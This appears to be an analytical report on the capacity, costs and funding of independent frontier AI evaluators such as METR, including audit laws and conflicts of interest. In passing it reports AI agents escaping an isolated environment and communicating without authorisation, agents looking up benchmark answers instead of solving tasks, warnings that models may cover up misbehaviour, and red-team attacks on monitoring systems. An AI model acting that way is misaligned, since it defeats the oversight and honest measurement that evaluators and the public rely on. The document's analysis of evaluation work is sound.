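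The average premium probably also reflects who accepts the work. Professionals who would earn less through micro1 than in their main jobs have little reason to sign up, so most of them are missing from the data. Freelancers may also want more per hour to make up for irregular work and the lack of a pension or paid holiday.

A better test of scarcity is how many more qualified people come forward when pay rises. By that test, Barnes's complaint is stronger evidence than the micro1 data, because METR offered very high salaries and still could not find enough researchers. But the complaint concerns a different group, permanent staff who can decide what specialists should do. METR raised commitments of around $71 million in six months, so it could easily pay a 50% premium for a few thousand hours of a specialist's time.

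### Evaluators inside the companies

An evaluator needs many more people to study a company than to test one model. METR's attack on Anthropic's monitoring system in early 2026 took one person three weeks. In a similar exercise at OpenAI, which METR published in October, one METR employee and one from Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, found several new vulnerabilities in three weeks. METR's study of how far AI was speeding up research at Anthropic took about 27 person-weeks. Six METR employees are working with the access that Anthropic granted in October, and they now have company hardware and office space, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*.

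The six METR researchers granted employee-level access at Anthropic are about a sixth of the staff METR had in July. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* notes that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI have all signed a White House agreement on independent evaluations. Putting six people in each company would take 36, slightly more than METR's whole July staff.

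Anthropic gives this level of access only to evaluators in the top tier of a three-tier system, and METR is so far the only one. In the lowest tier, organisations such as SecureBio, a biosafety nonprofit, carry out narrow reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish. Evaluators in the middle tier receive more information and can publish without approval. Narrow reviews make good use of specialists, who don't need to understand the whole company, but needing permission to publish makes the reviews less independent.

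*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a paper that accompanied the launch of the nonprofit AVERI, makes the general case for letting outsiders see confidential information. Users, investors and governments want to know whether a developer's safeguards exist and work, but many of the details should stay secret, and interpreting them takes expertise. The paper therefore proposes that independent auditors examine the private information and publish conclusions that others can trust, as many other industries already do.

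METR's study of Anthropic shows what insiders can learn. From public models alone, one could argue that progress had jumped once, with Claude Mythos, and had otherwise kept its old pace. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi writes that adding unreleased models made that argument untenable, and that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration. After reading the study, METR's Ajeya Cotra thought that Anthropic had apparently already crossed its threshold for dramatic acceleration, although Anthropic had reported in August that it had not.

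Anthropic has given six independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks. It compares the arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators station inspectors permanently in the largest banks. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs welcomes the access in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, but thinks the team is far too small. He points out that large banks get whole teams of examiners, rotating staff and procedures that regulators have developed over decades. He expects six people who are designing their own tests to spend most of their time keeping up with the volume of documents that employees receive. He wants Anthropic to admit more evaluators as its models become more capable.

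How much a small team misses depends on how many traces a problem leaves. If the team reads a random 5% of a company's documents and a problem appears in 20 documents, its chance of seeing at least one of them is

1 − 0.95^20 = 64%

If the problem appears in only one document, the chance of finding it is 5%. METR's staff can do better by choosing what to read, and Anthropic encourages its employees to share information with them as they would with colleagues. Krell is still right about rare or well-hidden problems. Two or three people working full time were enough to study one question about Anthropic, but six are too few to certify that the company has no serious problem.

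Rotating inspectors would require even more people. Inspectors who share an office with the same colleagues for years may become reluctant to criticise them, so METR would eventually need a second team to take over from the first.

Incidents take evaluators away from planned work at short notice. Business Standard reported that in the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI's agents escaped from an isolated environment, found an unauthorised way to communicate and kept going for several days, and that hundreds of agents eventually took part. OpenAI invited METR and Redwood Research to investigate. METR carried out what it called a "brief independent investigation" of how the agents behaved, reasoned and collaborated. This meant reviewing transcripts on a very large scale, and an organisation of 35 people can hardly keep a team in reserve for such work.

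METR was busy even without another incident. Between 22 September and 20 November 2026, it published an evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5, testimony to the US Senate, two reviews of Anthropic's latest risk report, the monitoring study at OpenAI, the study of research at Anthropic and an update on what public models can do. Most of this work needed a risk analyst's judgment, so hiring more people to run tests would only partly have helped.

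### Audits with deadlines

Companies and legislators are now adding to the demand. Under the White House agreement, a set of voluntary commitments from September 2026, the six companies have until 31 December to hire outside auditors, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later, so the companies have to choose auditors before they know exactly what the auditors may have to check.

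Illinois passed an audit law, SB 315, in July 2026 that requires third parties to check whether developers keep their own safety promises. Irwin (2026), in *Independent AI auditors have a recruitment problem*, describes this requirement as fairly light. In November, Massachusetts legislators were still working on a stricter bill, with annual compliance audits and an independent evaluation of catastrophic risk roughly every four months. The FRONTIER Act, a bill in the US Congress, would have auditors judge whether the largest developers' safety practices are good enough, though it is unlikely to pass in the current session. In Europe, the code of practice for general-purpose AI calls on developers of models that could pose systemic risks to give external evaluators free access, according to Fortune (2026). Free access saves evaluators money, but they still need people to use it.

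These laws would need people with different skills. A financial or security auditor could probably learn fairly quickly to check whether a company ran the tests it had promised. Judging whether those tests could rule out a danger requires a risk analyst. A light law is therefore much easier to staff, but its auditors might confirm that a company had kept a promise that was too weak.

A rough calculation shows how many people a rule like the one in Massachusetts might require. Suppose it applied to six developers, each with three risk evaluations a year, and each evaluation took as much work as METR's 27-week study of Anthropic:

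6 × 3 × 27 = 486 weeks of work

At 45 working weeks a year, this comes to about 11 people. But METR's study addressed only one question. If biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and automated research each needed as much work, the total would be about 43 people, not counting the annual compliance audits. It would be higher if each company had several new models to evaluate. Forty-three people is a tiny number for the AI industry, but it is more than METR's entire staff in the summer, and METR's staff already had other work.

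Governments and auditors rely on the same evaluators. METR partners with the UK's AI Security Institute and gives technical assistance to the European AI Office. If it moved staff from such work to audits, the added audit capacity would come partly from help that governments now receive.

Painter told Business Insider that if an industry norm or a government rule made the auditor's role clear, more employees of AI companies might join METR and the field could grow very quickly. Kevin Frazier, a law professor at the University of Texas who teaches some of the necessary skills, is more doubtful. He told Irwin that very few people can answer the technical and governance questions involved. Painter may be right about the next few years, since a legal requirement would make auditing a safer career. But a requirement can do little for audits due within months, because even people who already have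 the skills need time to change jobs.

### Accreditation, training and secondment

Accreditation would help governments and companies recognise a competent auditor. AVERI, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, is designing standards for this purpose. Its co-founder Miles Brundage, formerly of OpenAI, defines frontier AI auditing as rigorous third-party verification of a developer's safety and security claims, and evaluation of its systems and practices against relevant standards. Brundage says in *The Launch of AVERI* that the institute wants such audits to become universal. Nat Purser, who directs its US policy work, told Irwin that continuous auditing is "a really intensive ask" but not an insurmountable one.

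Accreditation does not add evaluators to the field, and strict entry rules would at first reduce the number of eligible auditors. Loose rules carry a different risk, because in the leading proposals governments license private organisations that compete to certify developers. LawAI's *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* objects that auditors have a conflict of interest when developers choose them. It would instead require developers to buy liability insurance, so that insurers lose money if they misjudge a risk. Insurers would have a better incentive to judge risks accurately, but they would need the same scarce analysts. A practical first step would be to accredit organisations for particular jobs, so that a firm that can do compliance audits could start on those before it was competent to judge catastrophic risk.

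Two members of Congress, Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, are working on a bill about the transition. Jacobs told Irwin's publication, Transformer, that government would do part of the work while the private organisations grew. But government would have to recruit from the same small pool, probably at lower salaries.

Training could enlarge the pool, and the quickest gains should come from people who lack only one skill. Esposito and Zhang argue that writing the hardest test items takes four things: expertise in a field, judgment that no rulebook can replace, familiarity with how AI systems fail, and skill in designing tests. They call the people who have all four the "evaluative 1%", which is a label and not a measured share. Suppose it were accurate, and the four were unrelated and equally common. Each would then belong to about 32% of professionals. The share with exactly three would be

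4 × 0.316³ × 0.684 = 8.6%

Half of this group, or 4.3% of professionals, would lack either knowledge of AI failures or skill in test design. They might learn either in months through a course and some supervised practice, whereas expertise and judgment in medicine or law take years. Training all of them would raise the supply of evaluators more than fivefold. In reality the skills are surely not independent, and most of these people already have good jobs, but the example suggests teaching evaluation to experienced professionals before trying to turn new graduates into experts. Supervised practice would still take up existing evaluators' time.

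Secondment, in which one organisation lends staff to another, provides skilled evaluators faster than training does. The joint exercise at OpenAI, for example, needed only one person from METR and one from Redwood Research. Many more people with the right experience work in developers' own safety teams. Staff on loan from a developer would have a weak claim to independence when assessing their employer, and rival developers would be reluctant to share secrets with them. They could still write tasks, improve scaffolds or train newcomers, which would leave METR's permanent staff more time for the judgments that must be independent.

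### AI models as evaluators

Ansari and colleagues predict that human evaluators will always be needed. In their model, rubrics, tests and audit procedures lose value as AI systems, tasks and standards change, so people have to keep renewing them. They estimate that this work would take up 5 to 7% of labour in the long run. But they assume that only people can do it, so their result doesn't show whether AI will take over the job.

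For now, the evidence suggests that AI can do some of an evaluator's work much better than the rest. Models failed to design useful evaluations in the November tests by Kinniment and colleagues. They also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, Newsroom America reports. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist, was not surprised that they fell short on open-ended tasks. Developers have improved models at coding and mathematics by training them on problems whose answers a program can check, and it is harder to train a model this way to choose a research direction. Designing evaluations is work that METR needs to do, whereas scoring philosophical arguments only loosely resembles judging a safety argument.

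On software projects where checking progress is cheap, METR found that AI agents could finish work that would take human experts days or weeks. AI can therefore take over much of the elicitation engineer's work and the first screening of transcripts. The gain for the whole team is

1 / (1 − f + f/k)

where f is the share of working hours that AI speeds up and k is how many times faster that part becomes. If AI made 60% of a team's work five times as fast, the team's output would rise 1.9-fold. Even if that 60% took no time at all, output would rise only 2.5-fold, because people would still have to do the other 40%.

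The gain would be smaller if people had to check much of the AI's work. On 6 October 2026 METR warned that AI systems could cover up their own misbehaviour, and a model reviewing transcripts might miss a cover-up or even take part in it. People spot-checking the model's decisions would need to know the tasks well enough to recognise a kind of cheating it had not reported.

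## What evaluations cost and who pays

An AI model that reviews transcripts has to read every one of them, and someone pays for each token. The evaluator also needs computers, graders and staff. The cost of one evaluation is roughly

cost = m × k × (u + v + g) + S

where m is the number of tasks and k the number of runs on each. For a single run, u is the charge for using the model, v the computers it works on, and g the grading and checking. S is staff work that has to happen once, however many runs there are, such as setting up the scaffold and writing the report.

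The budget below is for a suite of 200 tasks. The prices are assumptions, with all staff at $150 an hour.

| Item | Assumption | One run per task | Six runs per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model usage | 10 million tokens a run at $3 per million | $6,000 | $36,000 |
| Computers | $2 a run | $400 | $2,400 |
| Screening by an AI model | $2 a run | $400 | $2,400 |
| Human review | 7% of runs, two hours each | $4,200 | $25,200 |
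| Engineers and analysts | 320 hours | $48,000 | $48,000 |
| Total | | $59,000 | $114,000 |

Six times as many runs don't quite double the total cost, because the engineers and analysts do most of their work once. But at 50 million tokens per run, the token budget at which models were still improving on AISI's hacking tasks, model usage rises to $180,000 of a $258,000 total.

The table leaves out the cost of building the suite. If human baselines alone cost $1 million and the suite lasts for ten models, the cost of each evaluation should include another $100,000.

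### Published prices

The EvalEval Coalition, which works on how researchers run and report evaluations, collected published evaluation costs in Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026). Most of the figures are for models that are now old.

| Test | Cost | What it paid for | Models and prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL) | About $40,000 | 21,730 runs: nine models on nine benchmarks | Models such as o3, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, at September 2025 prices |
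| GAIA, most expensive case | $2,829 | One agent on all 165 tasks | A model from the HAL leaderboard, without discounts for re-read text |
| PaperBench | About $9,500 | One agent replicating 20 research papers | o1, with o3-mini as the judge |
| MLE-Bench | About $5,500 | One agent entering 75 machine learning competitions | o1-preview |

*Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (HAL; Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) reports the cost of running coding, web browsing, science and customer service tests with shared software, which works out at an average of $1.84 and about 115,000 tokens a run. METR allowed GPT-5.1-Codex-Max 32 million tokens a run, nearly 280 times as many, so HAL's average is a poor guide to the price of testing a frontier model on long tasks. Token prices have also changed, so an evaluator should recalculate the cost from current prices and token counts instead of adjusting HAL's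 total.

The $40,000 covers only computing. Kapoor and colleagues note that, before they built their software, setting up one benchmark could take a person a week. At $150 an hour, nine such weeks would cost $54,000, more than the computing for all the runs. They also had to discard the results of one customer service test, after spending a significant amount on it, because they found that its scaffold leaked data about the tasks.

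Hugging Face supports the HAL figure with a $46,000 total from what it calls an independent reproduction. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026) is the source of that total. Ndzomga is a HAL co-author, and he added up the leaderboard's own records after it had grown, so his total confirms the arithmetic but is not a second measurement.

GAIA tests general assistants on questions that require web searches and reasoning. The $2,829 cost is the highest in Ndzomga's data, where the median is $140. Spending more doesn't guarantee better elicitation. Hugging Face lists an agent using o3 that cost $2,828 and answered 28.5% of the questions correctly, while another agent scored 57.6% for $1,686. On a web browsing test, one combination of model and scaffold scored 40% for $1,577 and another scored 42% for $171.

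In PaperBench, the agent has to reproduce the results of 20 machine learning papers, and an AI judge marks the work against 8,316 criteria. Hugging Face gives the parts of the bill: $400 of model usage per paper, $66 of grading, and 12 hours on a graphics processor at $1.50 an hour. For 20 papers this comes to

20 × ($400 + $66 + $18) = $9,680

which is close to the published $9,500. The choice of judge matters a great deal. With o1 as the judge, grading would cost about $830 a paper, or $16,600 in all, twice the price of the agent's own work. OpenAI also made a cheaper version that checks the agent's code without running it, for about $4,200, but a program can look right and still fail to reproduce a result.

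### What repeated runs buy

Models don't give the same performance every time, and HAL mostly ran each task once for each combination of model and scaffold. Hugging Face estimates that eight runs would make the results statistically credible:

8 × $40,000 = $320,000

An evaluator who needs reliable figures for only one of the nine models could repeat just that model's runs. If all nine models cost the same to run, the total would be about $71,000.

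How much precision the repeats buy depends on what the evaluator wants to know. If the tasks are a sample from a wider field of work, the standard error of the average score is

SE = √[(V + W/k) / m]

where V is how much success rates vary between tasks and W is the average variation between runs of the same task. Repeating a task reduces only W. Suppose a suite has 60 tasks, of which the model always solves 20, never solves 20 and solves the other 20 half the time. V is then 0.167 and W is 0.083. With one run per task the standard error is 6.5 percentage points, and with eight runs it is 5.4. Spending the same money on 480 different tasks, run once each, would bring it down to 2.3.

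Repetition helps much more when the aim is to measure performance on these particular tasks, for instance to see whether the model has improved since an earlier version. The error then no longer includes V, and eight runs cut it from 3.7 points to 1.3.

Repeated runs also measure reliability, which an average of single runs doesn't. A model could score 60% by always solving the same 60% of tasks, or by solving every task 60% of the time. Hugging Face cites τ-bench, a customer service test on which an agent's score fell from 60% on one run to 25% when it had to succeed in all eight. If the agent had had an independent 60% chance of solving each task on each run, it would have solved only 1.7% of tasks all eight times. It must therefore have been reliable on some tasks and inconsistent on others.

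For a dangerous task, one success may be enough to matter. A model that succeeds one time in ten has a 90% chance of failing a single run, and the evaluator might conclude that it lacks the ability. Eight runs would produce at least one success 57% of the time. Even $320,000 of repeated runs would miss many rare abilities, so it makes more sense to run the few most dangerous tasks dozens of times than to run everything eight times.

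### Why savings shrink as tests become more realistic

Researchers have made it very cheap to run the older kind of benchmark, a fixed set of questions with short answers. HELM, a broad language model test from 2022, cost up to $10,926 for one model. According to Hugging Face, later work ranked models in nearly the same order with 100 to 200 times less computing. Another team cut a 14,000-question test to 100 questions with an error of about 2%. Such cuts are possible because many questions overlap, so a model that can answer one can usually answer the others like it.

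Agent benchmarks have less to cut. The ones Ndzomga studied had between 45 and 307 tasks, each needing a long run whose result depends on the scaffold as well as the model. His method keeps only tasks that between 30% and 70% of earlier agents passed. The reason comes from item-response theory, in which the information a task gives about an agent's ability is proportional to

p(1 − p)

where p is the agent's chance of success. The product is 0.25 when p is one half, 0.21 at 30% or 70%, and under 0.05 when p is 5%.

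Ndzomga tested the rule on eight benchmarks, using some agents' results to choose the tasks and then predicting how the other agents would rank. The rule removed 44% to 70% of the tasks. This cuts the cost of a test by a factor of 1.8 to 3.3, slightly less than the factor of 2 to 3.5 that Hugging Face reports. The rank correlation with the full test, where 1 means an identical order, averaged 0.94 and never fell below 0.87. With randomly chosen tasks, it could fall to 0.54. On the six benchmarks with cost data, the rule saved about $447 per agent, from a typical bill of a little over $700.

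Ndzomga found that a reduced suite predicted agents' ranks much better than their full scores. For agents on an unfamiliar scaffold, even the best selection methods explained only 65% of the variation in scores between agents, compared with 90% in the easiest setting. He recommends publishing ranks and advises against using a reduced suite to make absolute claims about capability.

That is a serious limitation for frontier evaluations, where developers compare each model against a fixed threshold. The rule also discards the hardest tasks. Those tasks rank models poorly on their own (the correlation fell to 0.64 when Ndzomga kept only them), but they are needed to set an upper bound on capability. A lab could sensibly use the reduced suite to notice that a new model is unusually strong, then pay to run all the hard tasks.

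The method fails if too few tasks lie in the middle. In SciCode, a scientific programming test, only four of the 65 tasks did. Five to ten agents also have to take the full test before the selection is usable, and about 15 before it is stable. If a benchmark saturates after 20 agents, and the first ten take the full test while the rest take a version that costs 58% less, the total saving is 29%. A sudden jump in ability, which is most likely at the frontier, would shorten the benchmark's life and reduce the saving further.

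Some tests involve training a model, and these offer almost nothing to cut. The Well, a collection of 16 physics and biology datasets, tests designs for scientific models. An evaluator trains each new design five times on every dataset, for 12 hours at a time:

5 × 16 × 12 = 960 processor hours

At $2.50 an hour, this costs $2,400. Dropping a dataset would leave part of the question unanswered, and stopping the training early could change which design performs best. Tests of whether AI agents can do AI research have the same problem. METR's RE-Bench gives an agent up to eight hours and up to six high-end processors in each of seven research environments. The processors for one pass cost only $140 to $840, but that will rise if evaluators move to research projects that take weeks.

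### Sharing results

Hugging Face argues that much of the money is spent on repeating work. A developer may pay for a set of tests, a university may pay again to reproduce some of them, and an auditor may run the same models a third time. If the developer published every run in a common format, the university and the auditor could spend their budgets on new tests. The EvalEval Coalition offers such a format, called Every Eval Ever, with software that converts logs from Inspect and other common platforms.

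Ndzomga's study needed no new runs because it reused results from HAL and another leaderboard, Terminal-Bench, which publish every agent's result on every task. He suggests that all benchmark operators release one simple file with a row for each result, at almost no extra cost.

Hugging Face predicts that using each expensive result twice would save more than all the methods for shortening tests combined. This is plausible for tests that involve training a model, because other methods save little there. For agent tasks, though, using a result twice halves the cost per use, which is about what Ndzomga's selection method already achieves.

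Frontier evaluators can also share less. Publishing full transcripts can expose private tasks to later models, and Kapoor and colleagues found agents looking up benchmark answers on Hugging Face instead of solving the problem. Transcripts from biology or hacking tests may themselves be dangerous, and an evaluator may have promised to keep an unreleased model's behaviour confidential. Some duplication is also worth paying for. A regulator who reuses a developer's results saves money but has to trust the developer, which third-party evaluation should avoid. Two independent evaluators could still exchange private results under an agreement and repeat only a sample of the tests.

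### Who funds evaluations

Developers pay for most of the evaluations they report. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?*, a 2026 paper, traced every evaluation cited in 75 public system cards, the documents developers publish about their models, to the organisation that did it and that organisation's funders. Of the 519 evaluations, 68% were internal. The same few outside evaluators appeared in several developers' system cards, and some received money from developers whose models they helped test. The funding came from a small group of philanthropic, corporate and government sources, and was significantly more concentrated than chance would produce.

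These counts depend on what developers and funders disclose. Developers choose which tests to cite, so a system card can leave out an unpublished test or one an outside group ran after release. Counting citations also gives a one-day check the same weight as a weeks-long study. The 68% is therefore a share of the evaluations developers reported, and the internal share of money or working hours could be much higher or lower.

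Philanthropy pays for much of the independent evaluation work. In October 2024 METR announced support from The Audacious Project, a funding initiative housed at TED. The project was METR's first donor on an institutional scale. METR's other supporters include the Sijbrandij Foundation, Schmidt Sciences, The Pew Charitable Trusts and people from the trading firm Jane Street. METR has also received money from the UK's AI Security Institute, and a contract with the European AI Office provides a small part of its income.

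METR's progress report for September to November 2025 said that each of its three main lines of work could use about $5 million in 2026, or about $15 million in all. On 14 August 2026, METR announced around $71 million in commitments from the previous six months. Commitments can cover several years, so the two figures are not directly comparable. If each of METR's 35 staff cost $600,000 a year, including computers and office space, $71 million would support them for more than three years.

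Coefficient Giving, a large philanthropic funder, has tried to bring new groups into the field. Its request for proposals, issued under its former name, Open Philanthropy, offered grants of $200,000 to $5 million over six months to two years. The grants were for harder tests of dangerous abilities, better methods for predicting what models will do, and ways to give outsiders secure access. An earlier round, opened in November 2023, paid for benchmarks that the British and American government institutes later used to test models before release. Expressions of interest were due by 1 April 2025 for the later round, which Coefficient Giving now lists as closed.

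Coefficient Giving has since made larger grants to established organisations. One recipient is Epoch AI, the nonprofit research group that created the FrontierMath benchmark. Its *Funders* lists $22.7 million from Coefficient Giving in October 2026. This was general support, so it also pays for work other than evaluations. In July, Coefficient Giving gave Epoch AI $600,000 for computing. In the example budget, that would buy the model usage for about 16 evaluations at 10 million tokens a run, or three at 50 million.

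Depending on a few donors is risky even when they have no stake in the results. *Who Funds the Watchdogs*, an independent newsletter essay, estimates that the collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX in 2022 removed about $32 million a year from AI safety. It also points out that Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Coefficient Giving, is married to Anthropic's president and joined the company in January 2025. The essay goes too far when it says AI safety has no safeguards against such conflicts of interest. METR, for example, publishes a conflict-of-interest policy, and its incomplete list of major supporters does not name Coefficient Giving. The concern is more pressing for an evaluator that gets most of its money from one source and has no comparable policy.

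Governments can provide steadier funding. The UK's science department, DSIT (2025), budgeted £66 million for the AI Security Institute in 2025/26 and £60 million for each of the following four years. It described the later funding as enough to maintain current operations, which left little room for the cost of tests to rise each year. According to DSIT's annual report for 2025/26, the institute has tested more than 30 models and has over 100 technical staff. Its budget also funds safety research, so dividing it by the number of models would greatly overstate the cost of a test.

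The outlook improved on 24 October 2026. The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reports that the government announced an additional £120 million for the institute that day. Spread evenly over the three financial years from April 2027, this would raise the annual budget from £60 million to £100 million. The announcement came after AI models from OpenAI and Anthropic were involved in security incidents during testing, which suggests that governments may increase funding more in response to such incidents than to the rising cost of tests.

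### Free tokens and conflicts of interest

According to The Indian Express, AI companies give METR free tokens in exchange for help testing their models, and METR also uses the tokens for research and engineering. Free tokens save more money when runs are longer. In the example budget, they cut the cost of the six-run evaluation by about a third, from $114,000 to $78,000. At 50 million tokens a run, they cut it by 70%, from $258,000 to $78,000.

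An evaluator that relies on free tokens would have trouble replacing them. If a developer stopped providing them after a critical report, the evaluator would have to find another $180,000 for each evaluation or go back to shorter runs that understate what models can do. The evaluator's staff would know this even if the developer never threatened them. A reserve for buying tokens at the normal price would help with public models but not with unreleased ones.

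Government bodies may face a similar problem. OpenAI and Anthropic will provide up to £200 million in model credits for British work on biological security, according to Eastern Eye's *UK to spend £100m on AI biosecurity lab amid rising threat concerns*. The government is spending £100 million on a new AI biosecurity laboratory. The credits probably cost the companies less than their face value, and they tie part of the programme to those companies' models. The laboratory is separate from the AI Security Institute, but both answer to a government that needs to judge the two companies' products impartially.

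Beth Barnes has acknowledged that METR is not immune to conflicting incentives. An earlier fundraising appeal, *elizabethbarnes's quick takes*, was open to donations from individual employees of AI companies, provided they were not senior decision-makers and gave less than half of METR's funding. METR has since ruled out all such donations, but it still accepts free tokens, which are harder to give up.

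Direct payment creates a more obvious conflict of interest. Anthropic's *A new initiative for developing third-party model evaluations* offered to fund outside groups to build tests of advanced and dangerous abilities. Such funding can produce useful tests that nobody else would pay for, especially when other developers can use them. But Anthropic set the priorities, and a group that hopes for another grant has a reason to avoid tests the company would dislike. The conflict is smaller when a developer pays for a test before anyone knows the results than when it pays for an assessment of its own model.

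Illinois's audit law, SB 315, requires large developers to "annually retain a third party" (*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, 2026), so the company under audit hires and pays its auditor. Rules on payment can limit the resulting conflict of interest. Dave, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem*, mention minimum conditions proposed by the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluators. These cover access to models, pay that depends on the outcome, and when an evaluator should withdraw because of a conflict.

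Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes that frontier developers pay into a common fund for assessments, so that evaluators don't depend on the companies they assess. It cites the accounting failure at Enron as a warning about auditors who depend on their clients, and it argues that philanthropy is too unpredictable to support the field. The contributions need not be large. A staff of 43, which a strict audit law might require, would cost about $26 million a year at $600,000 per person, or $4.3 million from each of six developers. Compulsory contributions would protect evaluators better than voluntary ones, because a company could threaten to leave a voluntary fund after a bad result.

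A neutral fund would not remove every kind of influence. Leicht argues in *The AI Eval Political Economy* that developers can use alarming test results for publicity by choosing who gets access and which findings to feature in system cards. Evaluators then come under suspicion of helping to promote the models, even if they took no money from developers. Publishing results separately from the developer's own announcement would partly answer this criticism.

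### Rich organisations in a poor field

An evaluator's need for money can change, as Barnes's statements about METR illustrate. In her earlier appeal, she wrote that fundraising limited METR's recruitment to some degree because AI companies were offering such high pay. By the summer of 2026, she said that talent was the problem. Both statements may have been true of METR when she made them, but neither describes the whole field.

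The $71 million committed to METR would pay for 1,775 sets of runs like HAL's first one. Most other evaluators have nothing like it. Hugging Face points out that one pass through GAIA can cost more than a graduate student's annual travel budget. Comparing six models on PaperBench with three repeats would cost

6 × 3 × $9,500 = $171,000

which is most of the smallest grant that Coefficient Giving offered. HAL has paused its testing of new models to work on reliability, and eight repeats of its original runs would use up more than that grant.

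Hugging Face includes AI safety institutes among the groups that run out of money before they reach a technical limit. That claim seems wrong for Britain's institute, which has tens of millions of pounds a year and has run experiments with very large token budgets. The claim is more convincing for universities and journalists, who have neither a government budget nor free tokens. Another $10 million for METR would not help those groups unless METR shared its tools, results or computing with them. The same sum could fund 50 small teams at $200,000 each. They could check published results and test public models, though most would still lack the access and experience to assess an unreleased one.

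## Working out which limit binds

A donor choosing between METR and 50 small teams has to know which resource each lacks. Evaluators don't always know this, because the shortage that annoys people most may not be the one that limits output. Engineers who spend their days waiting for tokens will complain about tokens, even if the reviewers have a six-week backlog of finished runs.

### What to record

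The easiest evidence to collect is a log of dates. For each stage of an evaluation (access, elicitation, runs, review, analysis and publication), the team records when the work was ready, when someone started it and when they finished. Work piles up in front of the binding constraint, while people at later stages run short of work. A slow stage isn't necessarily the constraint. Elicitation may take two weeks per model without delaying anything, provided there are enough engineers to handle several models at once.

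Little's law, a standard result about queues, relates the number of evaluations waiting to the length of the wait:

L = λ × W

Here L is the average number waiting, λ is the number that pass through the stage each week, and W is the average wait in weeks. Suppose reviewers finish five evaluations in a 13-week quarter and two more are usually waiting. The average wait is then 2 ÷ (5/13), or about five weeks. Models arrive in bunches. For example, METR added three to its time horizon list on 6 August 2025. A queue during one busy fortnight is therefore weak evidence of a constraint, but a queue that is still growing after two quarters is a strong sign of one.

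If a testing window closes before anyone is free, the evaluator misses the model and no delay appears in the log. The team should therefore keep a list of the models it skipped and record the reason at the time, for example that the developer refused access, nobody was free, or no existing task suited the danger. The team should also count the days from each model's release to the published result, since a result that appears after the developer has released a successor is much less useful.

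These figures don't measure the quality of the results. To judge that, the team has to check whether each estimate falls inside the range its task suite can measure, which ended at about 16 hours for METR's January suite. It can also analyse the same runs in several reasonable ways. METR found that its results became more sensitive to such choices as its suite saturated, so a growing spread between analyses is an early warning of saturation. Ignoring that warning can leave a team with results it can't interpret. Claude Opus 4.6's estimated horizon was twice that of GPT-5.2, which had come out two months earlier, and Lee points out that nobody could tell whether progress had accelerated or the estimate was noisy. Kinniment and colleagues included robustness checks and time horizon diagnostics with their November results, which is good practice for any evaluator.

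A result within the range can still mislead if the tasks differ from the work that matters to the decision. In November 2026 OpenAI reported that its models did worse on real work assigned by its employees than on the easier-to-check tasks in METR's original suite, according to Newsroom America. The log should therefore include the decision each evaluation was for, so that someone can later check whether the tasks resembled the relevant work.

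Vacancies and unspent money help distinguish a shortage of people from a shortage of funds. A team with $2 million left over and four posts open for six months probably lacks people, while one that turns away good applicants lacks money. Vacancies have to be listed by job, because a team that can't find an infrastructure engineer may have no trouble finding risk analysts. Leftover money can also come from slow purchasing or a grant that arrived late in the year.

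With these records, the team can ask what it could have done last quarter with another reviewer, another week of access, another $100,000 of tokens or another ten tasks. The answer should name particular evaluations, because more of almost any resource would have let the team do more. For example, in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) discuss the investigation of OpenAI's agents after the attack on Hugging Face. They note that three outside researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices on seven questions agreed in advance, and could not query the main model involved. Three more researchers could have read more transcripts, but they still couldn't have tested how the model behaved under different conditions, so access was the constraint on that question.

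### An invented example

The following evaluator is invented. Each quarter its computing is enough for 12 evaluations, developers give it access to 8 models, and its reviewers can check 5. Every evaluation needs all three, so output is the smallest of the three numbers:

output = min(12, 8, 5) = 5

| Situation | Evaluations per quarter | Binding constraint | Informative results |
|---|---|---|---|
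| At the start | 5 | Reviewers | 5 |
| Twice the computing | 5 | Reviewers | 5 |
| Enough reviewers for 12 | 8 | Access | 8 |
| Enough reviewers, saturated suite | 8 | Tasks | 0 |

A result is informative here if it can show whether a model is above or below the level that matters for a decision. Hiring reviewers helps until the total reaches 8. After that, the manager should negotiate with developers instead.

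The shortage of reviewers can show up as a backlog or as skipped models. If the team starts work on all eight models, it leaves three sets of runs unreviewed each quarter. After a year, 12 sets are waiting, and at five reviews a quarter the last of them will wait about seven months. If the manager accepts only five models, every result arrives promptly, but the team skips three models a quarter. Looking only at delays would miss the shortage in this second case.

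Then the best models start solving nearly every task in the suite. The team still completes eight evaluations a quarter, 60% more than before it hired anyone, but none of them is informative. Doubling the computing, the access or the number of reviewers would not change that, so the team needs new tasks. If the new tasks were hard enough for half the models, the team would get four informative results a quarter, one fewer than it had at the start with far fewer reviewers.

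In practice, these resources are less separate than the arithmetic assumes. A good reviewer may be able to write tasks, and clearer tasks take less time to review. The arithmetic is still useful because it requires a manager to estimate each limit as a number, and results from later quarters can show whether the estimate was wrong.

### METR's public record

METR publishes enough about its time horizon work for outsiders to try some of these measures. These are the models that METR added over four quarters:

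| Quarter | New models on the list | Number |
|---|---|---|
| July to September 2025 | Grok-4, GPT-5, gpt-oss-120b, Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5 |
| October to December 2025 | GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, Kimi K2 Thinking, Claude Opus 4.5 | 3 |
| January to March 2026 | Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 |
| April to June 2026 | GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | 3 |

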